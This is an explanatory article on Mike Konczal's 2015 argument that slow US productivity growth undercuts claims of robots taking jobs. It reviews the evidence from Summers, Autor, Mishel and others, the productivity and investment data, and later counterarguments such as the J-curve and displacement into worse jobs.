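# Mike Konczal's argument that slow productivity growth contradicts claims of robots taking jobs

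## What did Konczal argue, and on whose evidence?

Mike Konczal is an American writer on economic policy who became known for his work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He later joined the National Economic Council in the Biden White House (Roosevelt Institute, 2024) and has worked at the Economic Security Project since 2025.

In 2015 Konczal published several blog posts against the idea that robots were taking Americans' jobs. Part of his case concerned labor productivity, which is output divided by the hours people work to produce it. Economists usually quote its annual growth rate. Over the long run, the World Economic Forum (2016) put the value of an American work-hour at five times its 1947 level. Konczal argued that if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy would need fewer hours of work for the same output, and output per hour would rise fast.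 In early 2015 it was rising slowly, so large-scale replacement was probably not under way. Konczal did not devise this argument, and almost all the evidence he published came from the economists Larry Summers and David Autor.

The debate grew out of the slow recovery from the Great Recession of 2007–2009. Four years after the recession had officially ended, the United States still had two million fewer jobs than before it, according to Autor and Dorn's *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*. Many commentators blamed machines. A 2013 Associated Press investigation, later quoted in The New York Review of Books, described millions of middle-class jobs as "obliterated by technology" and cited experts who expected most of them never to return. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT presented the best-known version of the idea in their book *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Their slides for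 a Washington forum, *The Future of Work in the Machine Age* (2015), described a "Great Decoupling" in which American productivity had grown since the 1970s while median wages stagnated.

People who blamed machines tended to prescribe education. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, organized that forum. In the forum's background paper, *The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine*, Kearney, Hershbein and Boddy (2015) noted that the median male worker's wage had risen just 3 percent between 1979 and 2014. They mentioned globalization and weaker unions, suggested that technology might matter especially, and called for a major effort to raise education and skills. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, attacked the paper before the forum met. He summarized its advice as "Let them eat education" in an article that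 the economist Brad DeLong excerpted in Equitable Growth's *The Intellectual War Over the Rise of the Machines Continues*. Konczal cited Mishel's article approvingly two days later.

### The post of February 20

The forum took place at the National Press Club on February 19, 2015. According to the Hamilton Project's program for *The future of work in the age of the machine* (2015), Brynjolfsson sat on the first panel with Autor, a labor economist at MIT; Summers, a Harvard professor and former Treasury Secretary; and Aneesh Chopra, a former White House chief technology officer. Melissa Kearney, the project's director, moderated.

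Konczal published his account the next day on the Roosevelt Institute's site as *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015). He warned readers that it would be mostly block quotations. He disputed the belief that automation and a lack of skills had restructured the economy since 2010. On that view, policies to raise spending and demand were irrelevant, and machines were a major cause of stagnant wages and inequality.

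Autor told the panel that a lot of aggregate data did not fit such a dramatic story, including that productivity was "not growing very rapidly." He also said that the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn, had been flat for ten years. Highly skilled workers were advancing more slowly and sometimes moving into less skilled jobs, while much of the job growth of the past 15 years had come in services that require little education and have to be done in person. Autor added that machines also complement people, because when a job mixes several tasks, making one cheaper raises the value of the others. His remark about productivity is loose. In 2013 he and Dorn had written that the productivity of American workers had "risen smartly" since the recession ended, and whether growth looks fast or slow depends a good deal on which years one counts.

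Summers then gave the reasoning behind the productivity argument. He said everyone can see technology spreading, and people can debate whether it makes workers more productive or leaves them unemployed, but productivity should surge either way. Yet the statistics for the last dozen years were "dismal," and he had not heard anyone reconcile the two observations satisfactorily. Summers called this a puzzle for all sides, and it is evidence against the robots story only for someone who trusts the statistics more than the anecdotes.

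A defender of that story can reply that new technology takes years to produce results. Summers accepted this as a forecast, but pointed out that a technology whose effects lie in the future cannot already have caused widespread job loss and inequality. He gave the example of a retailer, which would not dismiss its cashiers before its automatic checkouts worked. Installing them should, if anything, create jobs for a while, since the firm has to keep the old system running while paying technicians to build the new one. This is a good answer to the claim that machines had already eliminated many jobs, but a weaker one to the possibility that employers hold off hiring because they expect to automate soon.

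The skills argument in the second half of Konczal's title rests on different evidence. Chopra had defended training as a remedy. Summers replied that employers short of skilled people would bid up pay, but wages were growing at about 2 percent a year, no faster than five years before. He doubted that even 3 percent of the economy showed the rapid wage growth that goes with a shortage. He therefore argued that training would help some people win "a race to get a finite number of jobs" without creating more jobs. Pathe (2015), in *Will your job exist in the future*, independently reported the same exchange for PBS and added an Economic Policy Institute finding that real wages had fallen most between 2013 and 2014 among workers with bachelor's and advanced degrees.

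Konczal later used the same kind of test himself, in *Declining Entrepreneurship, Labor Mobility, and Business Dynamism* (Konczal and Steinbaum 2016), to study why Americans were changing jobs less often. If licensing rules and housing costs were holding workers back, the few who did move should have been paid more. Earnings had instead fallen most where mobility had fallen most, so Konczal and Steinbaum blamed weak demand for labor. But slow wage growth is evidence only against a shortage of workers. It doesn't rule out robots, because workers displaced by machines couldn't demand raises either. Of the evidence in the February post, slow productivity growth bears most directly on whether robots are taking jobs.

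Konczal then turned, as Summers had, to demand and worker power. Summers wanted labor markets tight enough that firms would have to compete for workers. He also thought the combination of record profits and very low real interest rates suggested that much of what firms book as profit is rent, which is income from market power or legal protection rather than from investment. Minimum wages, unions, profit sharing, patent terms and taxes all affect who gets this rent. Summers estimated that returning to the income distribution of 1979 would give the bottom 80 percent about $1 trillion more a year. Increasing the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage supplement for low-paid workers, by half would provide about 2.5 percent of that amount.

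The post contains no productivity series, chart or growth rate. Its only evidence that productivity was growing slowly is a phrase from Autor and an adjective from Summers. Konczal chose and framed this material and concluded that the robots story was finished, though he allowed that opinion might swing back just as quickly. The economist Marshall Steinbaum stated the inference more explicitly a few days later, in a piece that DeLong excerpted in Equitable Growth's *If the Rise of the Robots Is Moved*. Steinbaum wrote that worker productivity should show a large gain if either the optimists or the pessimists about technology were right, and that it did not. He still believed that workers were being displaced, but he blamed managers, owners and the policies that favored them.

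### How far Summers agreed

Konczal's quotations seem fairly accurate. A separate transcription of Summers's opening remarks, in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Watch*, has the "dismal" statistics and the reasoning around them in nearly the same words. The point about cashiers is harder to check. It is missing from the partial transcript on Summers's own website, *The Future of Work*, and the later part of that transcript can't independently confirm Konczal's quotations because it copies his text, including one of his joking link sentences, which it prints as Summers's words. The organizers' live tweets, which DeLong collected in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, do include Summers discussing job losses that come before productivity gains. But the tweet describes this as something people can observe, while Konczal describes Summers as struggling to see how it could happen.

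Konczal left out more important parts of what Summers said. Summers had introduced the productivity puzzle as a "confession of ignorance" that he thought anyone speaking confidently on the subject should share. He was also worried about the rise in the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were not working, from about 6 percent when he was a student to 16 percent by 2015. He did not expect full employment to change that figure much, and he left open whether technology was the cause.

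Summers also made a point that bears directly on the productivity argument, which is that a sector can become economically insignificant through its own progress. He gave the example of lighting, which has become about ten times more productive every decade for a century. Because people want only so much light, the lighting industry is now trivial, and further gains there barely affect the national figures. He thought the same was becoming true of a growing share of the economy.

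Summers had worked this out at greater length in a 2013 lecture, published as Summers (2014), *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*. The lecture contains a small model of machines that take jobs. In the ordinary textbook version, output Y depends on capital K and labor L, and more capital makes each worker more valuable. Summers let firms use some of their capital as a direct substitute for workers:

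Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

Here β is the share of capital in conventional use, and each unit of the remaining capital does the work of λ units of labor. Firms divide their capital so that the last unit earns the same return in either use. Output rises because firms use the new option only when it is profitable. Wages fall because the machines add to the effective supply of labor while leaving less conventional capital to work with. Capital's share of income therefore rises. Output per hour of human work also rises, since human hours do not grow. Summers's own model of job-taking machines therefore predicts productivity growth, which he could not find in the statistics.

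Summers remarked at the time that some thinkers feared productivity growth was over while others feared machines would displace everyone, and that both could hardly be right. He suggested that fast-improving industries run into limits on demand, so a growing share of the economy lies in fields such as health care and education, where productivity grows slowly. If that is correct, machines could eliminate jobs in one industry after another while average national productivity growth stays low. Konczal presented the puzzle without this possible solution. Summers cannot have thought it complete, though, because he told the panel he had never heard a satisfactory reconciliation.

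Before the panel, Summers had predicted "devastating consequences" from robots and artificial intelligence for people who do routine work, in a passage on Thomas Piketty's work that Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read* (2014) reproduced. Konczal's headline therefore surprised some readers, and Jim Tankersley of the Washington Post called Summers to ask what he had meant. The Post published the interview on March 3 as *Robots are hurting middle class workers and education won't solve the problem* (2015).

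The first half of that headline is stronger than anything Summers said in the interview. He described a wave of innovation that appeared to substitute for labor and was probably in its "early innings," and said it would be surprising if this had no effect on wages or employment. He gave the example of economics departments, which once had an assistant for every two professors and now had a couple of assistants for a couple of dozen professors. He thought technology had "likely been an important factor" in inequality and would probably be a substantial one in future, but he declined to call it the dominant factor and also named globalization, soft labor markets and rents. He stood by what he had told the panel about education, that better schooling was well worth paying for but that offering it as the solution to inequality was an evasion. He neither repeated nor withdrew the point about productivity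 statistics. He later went further, telling Axios that the way technology had reduced demand for labor was among the defining trends of the past 40 years.

Konczal responded to the interview within a day in *What are the Robots Doing?* (2015), separating three stories about robots. The first is that technology has contributed to some 35 years of stagnant wages, rising inequality and weakening labor force participation. The second is that technology, or workers' lack of skills, is to blame for the feeble recovery after 2009. The third is that robots will end work altogether. Konczal said that Summers and Autor had demolished only the second story. He agreed with Summers that technology was one cause of the long-term problems in the first, along with globalization, social change and public policy.

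Konczal's report of Summers is defensible only with that correction. In February, Konczal had argued against the belief that machines were a major driver of wage stagnation and inequality, and the word "demolished" is too strong for a speaker who began by admitting ignorance.

### The post on Derek Thompson

Konczal's *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy*, published on June 29, 2015, responded to "A World Without Work," Derek Thompson's long cover story in The Atlantic. Thompson raised the possibility, in a passage that Commonweal quoted, of "an era of technological unemployment" in which the total number of jobs falls steadily and permanently, though he called the signs so far murky. Konczal expected Thompson's article to be the best of its kind and hoped it would be the last for a while.

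Konczal began his reply with history and used no productivity statistics. A magazine of the 1850s, he argued, could have correctly predicted that farming would shrink from 70 percent of the workforce to 20 percent over a century, and wrongly concluded that work would end. He then accused participants in the debate of switching between two claims. The first is that technology has weakened wages and shut some people out of work in recent decades, though in his view institutions have as much to do with this as machines. The second is that technology will eventually eliminate work, which evidence for the first claim does not prove. This distinction also limits Konczal's own side. A dozen years of poor productivity growth may count against the belief that machines have already transformed the labor market, but it cannot show what machines will do later.

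Most of the post concerns how stories about robots taking jobs affect politics. Konczal said he already met liberal groups who felt that nobody needs to organize a union or press for full employment if work is about to vanish. He thought this attitude made them resigned to low wages. Even if total hours fell 4 percent every year, a deliberately extreme assumption, Americans would still have an enormous amount of work ahead of them, and its pay and conditions would still matter. He also complained that writers ignore the transition to less work. Work could shrink because some people leave the labor force or because everyone works shorter hours, and the two call for different policies.

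Konczal also criticized the same writers for asking what people would do with their leisure instead of who would own the machines. If robots did most of the work, the assets behind them would probably soar in value, and a small group might own most of those assets. He saw no reason to expect that group to share. People whose labor had lost its value might spend their days "as refugees trying not to starve," and he thought that society's politics could be closer to fascism than to equality.

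One passage returns to productivity but makes a different claim from the one in February. Konczal doubted that productivity could grow enough to bring about a world without work while labor was weak, because stagnant or falling wages give employers little reason to build machines that replace people. He mentioned periods when low unemployment accompanied faster productivity gains, but didn't say which. The idea is plausible, and it changes how one should read the February evidence. If cheap labor holds automation back, slow productivity growth is partly a result of the weak job market, and we can learn little from it about what employers would do with the same machines once workers became scarce and expensive.

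## Why should job losses to machines show up in productivity, and what did the data show?

The productivity argument rests on an identity, meaning a statement that is true by definition. An economy's output equals the number of hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour. For small yearly changes this gives

output growth ≈ growth in hours + growth in output per hour

Labor productivity is output per hour of human work. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces the official productivity figures, output rises 3 percent and hours rise 2 percent, so productivity rises 1 percent. If output stays level and employers need 5 percent fewer hours to produce it, each remaining hour yields 1/0.95 of what it did before, so productivity rises 5.3 percent. Hours can fall without a rise in productivity only if output falls too, as in a recession.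 But people who fear robots expect machines to do the work instead, which would keep output from falling.

### How fast would productivity have to grow?

In the scenario in Konczal's June post for the Roosevelt Institute, total hours fall by 4 percent a year for 34 years, which leaves 0.96^34, or about 25 percent, of the original hours. If output stayed flat, productivity would have to grow by 1/0.96 − 1, or about 4.2 percent a year, and an hour of work would end up producing four times as much. If output grew 2 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by 1.02/0.96 − 1, or about 6.3 percent a year. These growth rates are calculated from the scenario and are not Konczal's own numbers. The fastest productivity growth in any business cycle in the bureau's record since 1948 was 3.6 percent a year, between 1948 and 1953.

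The same calculation applies to the best-known forecast of the period. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and found 47 percent of American employment in the high-risk group. They thought these jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two." If 47 percent of hours disappeared over 20 years and output stayed flat, productivity would grow by about 3.2 percent a year. If the hours disappeared over ten years, it would grow by about 6.6 percent a year. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, and they noted that firms may not adopt labor-saving inventions where labor is cheap.

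Dean Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, had already done this calculation in the center's *Folks Worried About Robots Taking Our Jobs Need to Learn Arithmetic* (2016). He got 3.1 percent, probably by using the yearly fall in hours instead of the yearly rise in output per hour. He pointed out that this was barely above the 2.9 percent a year he gave for 1947 to 1973, a period of low unemployment and fast-rising wages. He therefore saw nothing frightening in the productivity growth itself, even if the forecast came true in full.

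That comparison is only partly reassuring, because employment held up after 1947 thanks to output growing about as fast as productivity or faster. Between late 2007 and late 2016, business output grew by only 1.4 percent a year. If productivity had grown by 3.2 percent a year with output growth still at 1.4 percent, hours would have fallen by about 1.8 percent a year, or 30 percent over two decades. Workers would have lost their jobs even if the failure was one of economic policy and not of technology, as Baker would argue, perhaps rightly.

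### What the productivity figures showed

Lawrence Mishel and Heidi Shierholz set out the historical record in the Economic Policy Institute's *Robots, or automation, are not the problem* (2017). All figures are average annual growth rates, in percent.

| Period | Labor productivity | Capital investment | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 10.6 | – |
| 1973–95 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
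| 1995–2002 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| 2002–07 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 2007–16 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Even if output stayed flat, the 47 percent forecast would require productivity to grow more than twice as fast as the actual 1.3 percent, and Konczal's scenario would require it to grow more than three times as fast. Automation on that scale had not begun by 2016. The test is much worse at detecting automation on a small scale. If machines took over an extra 1 percent of work hours each year, productivity growth would rise by about one percentage point, and a slowdown elsewhere in the economy could hide that.

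The exact numbers depend on the series. Mishel and Shierholz used John Fernald's series, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, which covers the whole business sector. The official figure for 1947–73, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector*, is 2.8 percent rather than their 3.3. Farming probably accounts for most of the gap, since it was shedding workers and mechanizing quickly in those years. If so, the gap illustrates the productivity argument on a small scale, because an industry where machines replaced many people noticeably raised the national figure.

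Measured productivity growth depends more on the period chosen than on the data series. During the recession, output fell by 6.7 percent and hours by 9.9 percent, so output per hour rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that nearly half of productivity growth between late 2007 and late 2016 came in the year to the fourth quarter of 2009. Productivity rose 5.4 percent in that year, then only 4.7 percent in total over the next seven years. This helps explain why Autor described productivity so differently in 2013 and 2015.

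Summers's claim in Konczal's February post that the statistics had been dismal for a dozen years also looks too strong. Yearly figures from a later Bureau of Labor Statistics review average about 1.8 percent for 2003 through 2014. That is below the 2.3 percent average from 1947 to 2007, but Summers's dozen years include 2003 and 2004, when productivity grew by 3.8 and 2.9 percent. The dismal years were 2011 to 2014, when it grew by about 0.6 percent a year. The data strongly contradict the claim that robots caused the weak job market of those years. Employers increased hours by 1.9 percent a year in the five years to late 2016, faster than the average of 1.1 percent per business cycle since 1948.

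A national average could hide rapid automation in particular industries, as Summers's example of lighting suggests. The Center for Economic and Policy Research therefore looked at grocery stores, many of which had installed the automatic checkouts that Summers had used to illustrate the argument. Output per hour in grocery stores had hardly changed between about 2005 and 2013, and in restaurants it had recently fallen. These are only two industries, but both employ many people and are obvious places to look.

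### Why investment is a separate test

Replacing workers with machines requires investment in the machines. If statisticians underestimated output, perhaps because they missed improvements in digital services, measured productivity would be too low, but a surge in spending on robots and software would still show up in investment data. The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) therefore used both productivity and capital investment as measures of automation. Mishel and Shierholz found that investment had slowed along with productivity, and that growth in hardware and software after 2007 had fallen to less than a third of its rate in the late 1990s.

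An earlier version of their table was less convincing. In *The Missing Footprint of the Robots*, Mishel wrote that every type of capital investment had sped up in the late 1990s, but his figures showed growth in information equipment slowing from 3.1 to 2.5 percent. He also put its growth in 2002–07 at 1.2 percent, while the 2017 table has 8.0. Both versions show growth slowing sharply after 2002, and official data support this. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends* (2018), growth in computer capital drops from 40.6 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 13.5 percent in 2000–07 and 4.8 percent in 2007–16. Computer capital itself fell slightly in 2016, for the first time since the series began in 1987. Growth in software halved from each of these periods to the next.

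The bureau also measures capital per hour worked, which bears more directly on the claim that robots are taking jobs. When a machine replaces a worker, capital goes up and hours go down, so capital per hour should rise especially fast. It grew by 3.7 percent a year in 1995–2000, 3.2 percent in 2000–07 and only 1.3 percent in 2007–17. The bureau divides labor productivity growth into the contributions of capital per hour and changes in workers' skills, plus a remainder called multifactor productivity, which covers better methods and technology. Productivity growth fell by 1.5 points after 2007, of which roughly 0.6 points came from slower growth in capital per hour and 0.9 from multifactor productivity. Weak investment is thus one reason productivity slowed, so the investment test is not fully independent of the productivity test.

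Because computers keep getting cheaper, firms might automate more while spending less. This should not distort these series much if statisticians adjust for quality correctly, since the series measure the real services that equipment provides rather than dollars spent. A harder objection to dismiss is that weak sales and cheap labor may have held investment down, whatever the equipment could do. This objection applies to the productivity figures too.

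### Was weak demand to blame?

The official figures for 2000–07 fit the claim that robots were taking jobs better than those for any later period up to 2016. Productivity and capital per hour both grew quickly, while hours worked barely grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw employment separating from productivity in these years. Mishel had addressed this period in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don’t Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s* (2013), before Konczal wrote on the subject.

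Mishel rearranged the identity so that growth in hours equals output growth minus productivity growth. Bernstein (2014), in *Before blaming the robots, let’s get the policy right*, repeated the calculation for New York Times readers with Mishel's numbers for the whole economy:

1989–2000: 1.5% = 3.3% − 1.8%

2000–07: 0.3% = 2.4% − 2.1%

Growth in hours worked fell by 1.2 percentage points. Faster productivity growth accounts for 0.3 points of that and slower output growth for the other 0.9. Bernstein estimated that the country would have gained another seven million full-time jobs if output had kept growing at 3.3 percent. Mishel added that fast productivity growth doesn't have to reduce employment, since in the late 1990s productivity grew even faster, at 2.4 percent a year, while hours grew by 1.9 percent. He blamed the slowdown on the collapse of the technology-stock and housing bubbles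 and a weak policy response. Bernstein also blamed trade deficits.

The case is somewhat weaker in the bureau's figures for nonfarm business, which exclude government as well as farms. Between the 1990–2001 and 2001–07 cycles, growth in hours fell from 1.6 to 0.2 percent and output growth from 3.8 to 2.9, while productivity growth rose from 2.1 to 2.7. Faster productivity growth then accounts for about two fifths of the slowdown in hours, instead of a quarter. Mishel's supporting claim that business capital grew about half as fast in the 2000s as in the 1980s or 1990s is also hard to reconcile with the official series, which shows capital growing at a 3.3 percent rate in 2000–07, well below the rate of the late 1990s boom but only slightly below that of 1987–95.

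An identity also cannot show what caused what. Machines might themselves reduce output growth if displaced workers have less to spend. Bernstein raised this possibility and replied that investment had slowed, and that it would make no sense for businesses to adopt technology that produced both fewer jobs and less growth. The point about investment is fair, but the second reply fails because a firm buys a machine to cut its own costs and has no reason to care what happens to total spending. Bernstein conceded that none of the evidence was conclusive. Weak demand is still the more plausible main cause, given two burst bubbles and a large trade deficit. Mishel and Bernstein showed that the slowdown in jobs could be explained without robots, but they did not show that robots played no part.

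### Same data, different worries

Baker made the productivity argument in newspapers between Konczal's two posts. In *The job killing robot myth*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Baker (2015) wrote that productivity had grown by 1.4 percent a year over the past decade and by less than 1 percent in the last two years. He added his own point in the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Cheap Thoughts on Productivity Growth* (2016), which was that policymakers who feared that robots would take all the jobs also feared that an aging country would have too few workers to support its retirees. The first fear requires productivity growth to soar, while the second requires it to collapse. In ZNetwork's *The Reign of the Robots*, Baker compared holding both fears to expecting record rains and a severe drought at once, and noted that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates out of concern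 that labor would run short.

He was right that an economy can't have too many workers and too few at the same time, but the two fears can be about different periods or occupations. Someone could expect a shortage of workers in the 2020s and a surplus in the 2040s, or a shortage of nurses alongside a surplus of clerks.

Four weeks after Konczal's June post, Matthew Yglesias (2015) agreed in *The automation myth* that robots weren't taking jobs, but argued that this was the real trouble. From 1950 to 1973, when productivity grew fastest, the average worker's annual hours fell from 1,909 to 1,797 while employment and wages rose. Yglesias cited a White House estimate that the average household would have had $30,000 more income in 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its 1948–73 pace, but only $9,000 more if inequality had stayed at its 1973 level. He suspected that people overestimated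 digital technology because it had transformed entertainment and the media, which take up much of their free time but employ few of them.

Yglesias expected slow productivity growth to force a choice between higher taxes and lower benefits as the population aged, but Baker thought even modest growth would outweigh the cost of retirees. Yglesias wanted faster automation, though he said little about how to achieve it, and proposed spending the gains on earlier retirement, longer vacations and parental leave. Baker wanted more government spending, low interest rates and, in *The Future of Work*, his article for Pacific Standard, a cheaper dollar and shorter working hours. He also favored weaker patents, arguing that without patents robots would be cheap and their owners less rich. The Economic Policy Institute put more weight on unions, labor standards and higher top tax rates because, unlike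 Yglesias, it blamed stagnant pay mainly on workers' lack of power.

Baker came closest to Konczal's idea that stronger labor would speed up productivity growth, and his explanation did not depend on robots. He argued that a convenience store that had to pay its clerk $20 an hour would stop opening at night to sell milk to three customers an hour. He estimated that halving employment in shops and restaurants, with little loss of measured output, would raise national productivity by 11 percent. By his reasoning, a later surge in productivity would not be enough evidence that machines had caused it.

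## Can machines take jobs without raising productivity much?

Critics of the productivity argument accept its arithmetic but reply that the gains come late, that statisticians miss them, or that people who lose their jobs to machines take other jobs where they produce less. Most were answering other writers who had made the same argument, such as Yglesias and the economist Paul Krugman. No direct reply to Konczal is known.

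### Do the gains arrive late?

In the 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson and two other economists, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, considered four explanations for slow productivity growth in a time of impressive inventions. Hopes for the new technology might be false, the statistics might be wrong, or a few firms might be capturing the benefits at others' expense. The three economists favored the fourth explanation, that new technology takes years to raise productivity.

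Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modeled this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. Factory owners, for example, took about a generation to rearrange their plants around electric power. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work but mostly don't count the result as output, because a better way of running a warehouse is not something the firm sells. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first. Later the firm produces more without a visible increase in equipment or staff, and measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs like a J.

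Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the uncounted investment. When investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its training and procedures. Earlier research had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer hardware and software; Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10. On that assumption, the true level of multifactor productivity in early 2017 was about 18 percent above the measured level because of software alone. In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimated the combined effect of hardware and software at 15.9 percent by the end of 2017.

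These are large corrections, but they do not explain the productivity slowdown. Measured multifactor productivity growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17, a drop of 1.23 points. In the corrected series it fell from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, a drop of 1.68 points. Firms were already making hidden investments in the 1990s, so the correction raises growth more in the earlier period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported this result themselves, noting that it assumes a dollar of computer spending brought the same amount of hidden investment throughout. The method also treats high stock prices as a sign of useful assets. If Summers was right that much of recorded profit is rent, some of what the method counts as hidden investment is market power.

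Even if the J-curve is entirely right, it does little to defend the claim that machines had already taken jobs on a large scale. By Summers's point about timing, if the productivity gains are still to come, most of the job losses are too. And by the 2018 estimates, software caused almost no undercount of productivity growth in 2010, when the job market was near its worst.

Later evidence supports the idea that productivity is undercounted, but the undercount is too small to reconcile Frey and Osborne's forecast with the official figures. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025) followed firms after bursts of spending on intangible assets and found that the usual methods understated their productivity by about 3 percent over seven years, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. If Frey and Osborne's forecast had been coming true while output stayed flat, productivity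 would have had to grow nearly two percentage points a year faster than the official figures showed.

The J-curve matters more for predictions. According to MIT IDE's *New Research Addresses AI-Productivity Paradox* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that the recent slowdown could not be used to predict future productivity growth. Konczal could have agreed, since he had separated claims about recent decades from claims about the end of work.

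### Are free digital goods missing from the figures?

Output statistics largely leave out free services such as search engines, maps and videos, which could make productivity growth look slower than it is. In separate work that Chicago Booth summarized, Syverson found that this omission could explain only part of the slowdown. He calculated that without the slowdown, Americans would have produced 15 percent more in the third quarter of 2015, a gap of $2.7 trillion a year. The largest estimate he collected of what free digital services are worth to their users, beyond what they pay, was less than a third of that gap.

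He also found that productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, and did not slow more in those that produce or use a lot of digital technology, which is evidence against the mismeasurement theory. For mismeasurement to explain even a modest part of the gap, the true growth of the industries that make and service this technology would have to be several times what statisticians recorded. Free services may well make people better off than the figures suggest, but they can't account for most of the slowdown.

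They are also mostly irrelevant to the dispute about jobs. A robot that welds cars or a machine that takes restaurant orders helps produce things that customers pay for, and statisticians count those.

A columnist for UnHerd made a better version of the objection in a November 2017 reply to the journalist James Surowiecki. If machines make a product so cheaply that it becomes free, it largely drops out of measured output, which doesn't count free things like fresh air. Suppose that 50 people each produce $60 of output an hour and another 50 each produce $30, for an average of $45. If software then makes the first group's product free and they never work again, half the workforce has lost its jobs and measured output per hour has fallen by a third, to $30.

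This is an exception to the productivity argument in principle, and it resembles Summers's point about lighting, but it requires whole industries to stop charging for what they make. By 2017 some news and reference publishers had done so, but hardly any providers of housing, food, transport or health care had, and people spend most of their money on those. Total measured output would also have had to shrink, but it was growing.

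### What if displaced workers take worse jobs?

In another version of the example, the price of the machines' output stays the same. Of 100 workers, 50 again produce 60 an hour each and the other 50 produce 30 each. New machines let 40 people do the work of the first 50, which leaves ten people looking for other work.

| What the ten workers do next | Total output per hour | People working | Average | Rise in productivity | Rise per year if spread over a decade |
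|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they become jobless | 4,500 | 90 | 50 | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Take jobs producing 30 an hour | 4,800 | 100 | 48 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Take jobs producing 15 an hour | 4,650 | 100 | 46.5 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Each row has the same machines and the same number of people losing their jobs, but productivity rises more than three times as much if the ten become jobless as if they end up in the worst jobs. The productivity argument is therefore much stronger against mass joblessness than against displacement into worse work. An increase of 0.3 points a year would be almost impossible to see in the national figures, even though a tenth of the workforce had gone from producing 60 an hour to producing 15.

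The journalist Ryan Avent, who wrote *The Wealth of Humans*, built an account of the economy on this possibility. In *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity* (2017), he asked readers to imagine a robot that could suddenly do the work of 30 percent of the workforce. He argued that employment would fall by less than 30 percent, because most of the displaced workers would have bills to pay and little public support. They would compete for other jobs and push wages down until employers could profit from hiring them for work of very little value, such as being the fifth landscaper in a rich technology executive's household.

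In the example, moving the ten workers into worse jobs cannot by itself lower productivity, or even keep it flat, because they always add something to total output. Avent's explanation therefore also depends on his claim that low wages discourage firms from automating elsewhere. He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when British employers adopted steam engines early because their workers were expensive and their coal was cheap. He accepted that computing had become very cheap, which should have encouraged automation even at low wages. But he argued that the main expense is reorganizing a business around the computers, which firms put off while labor is cheap.

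This step can close the gap. Suppose that, without the new machines, employers of the 50 less productive workers would have invested enough over the decade to raise their output from 30 to 33 an hour. Average productivity would have risen from 45 to 46.5. If the machines arrive instead, the ten displaced workers end up producing 15 an hour each, and wages fall so far that those employers cancel their investment, average productivity still rises to 46.5. An economist looking only at the national productivity figures could not tell which had happened.

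So Avent's account is consistent, and Konczal could not easily reject its main mechanism, because he had used it himself in June 2015. They disagreed about why labor was cheap. Avent largely blamed technology, including its role in moving work abroad, while Konczal put more weight on weak demand and weak unions. In New Left Review in 2019, Aaron Benanav agreed that too few jobs were available and expected the shortage to show up as underemployment rather than mass unemployment, but he attributed it to decades of economic stagnation. All three accounts fit low wages, high employment and slow productivity growth, so these facts alone give no reason to prefer Avent's.

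Data on occupations are more useful here, because they can reveal displacement that leaves productivity unchanged. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens calculated for the Economic Policy Institute the share of total employment that shifted from shrinking to growing occupations in each decade. It was 13.2 percent in the 1970s, 9.3 percent in the 1990s and 6.3 percent in 2000–10. If the ten workers in the example all changed occupation, that alone would be a shift of 10 percent, more than the total from all causes in the 2000s. This is good evidence against displacement on that scale, although the measure would miss people who lost a job and found the same kind of work for less money.

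Amazon shows how hard it is to test the cheap-labor story on a single company. In The Long and Short's *Too many people, not enough jobs*, Avent named Amazon's warehouses as places that the company could automate but had little incentive to. According to Derek Thompson's *So, Where Are All Those Robots?* (2017), Amazon had more than 40,000 warehouse robots by May 2017, and the growth of online shopping was creating tens of thousands of warehouse and transport jobs.

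### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University separate two effects of automation on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the loss of work when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the work created in tasks that people still do, because the machine lowers costs, prices fall, and customers buy more.

The balance depends on how much money the machine saves. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), *Robots and Jobs*, the saving is

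π = 1 − (cost of the task done by a robot) / (cost of the same task done by a worker)

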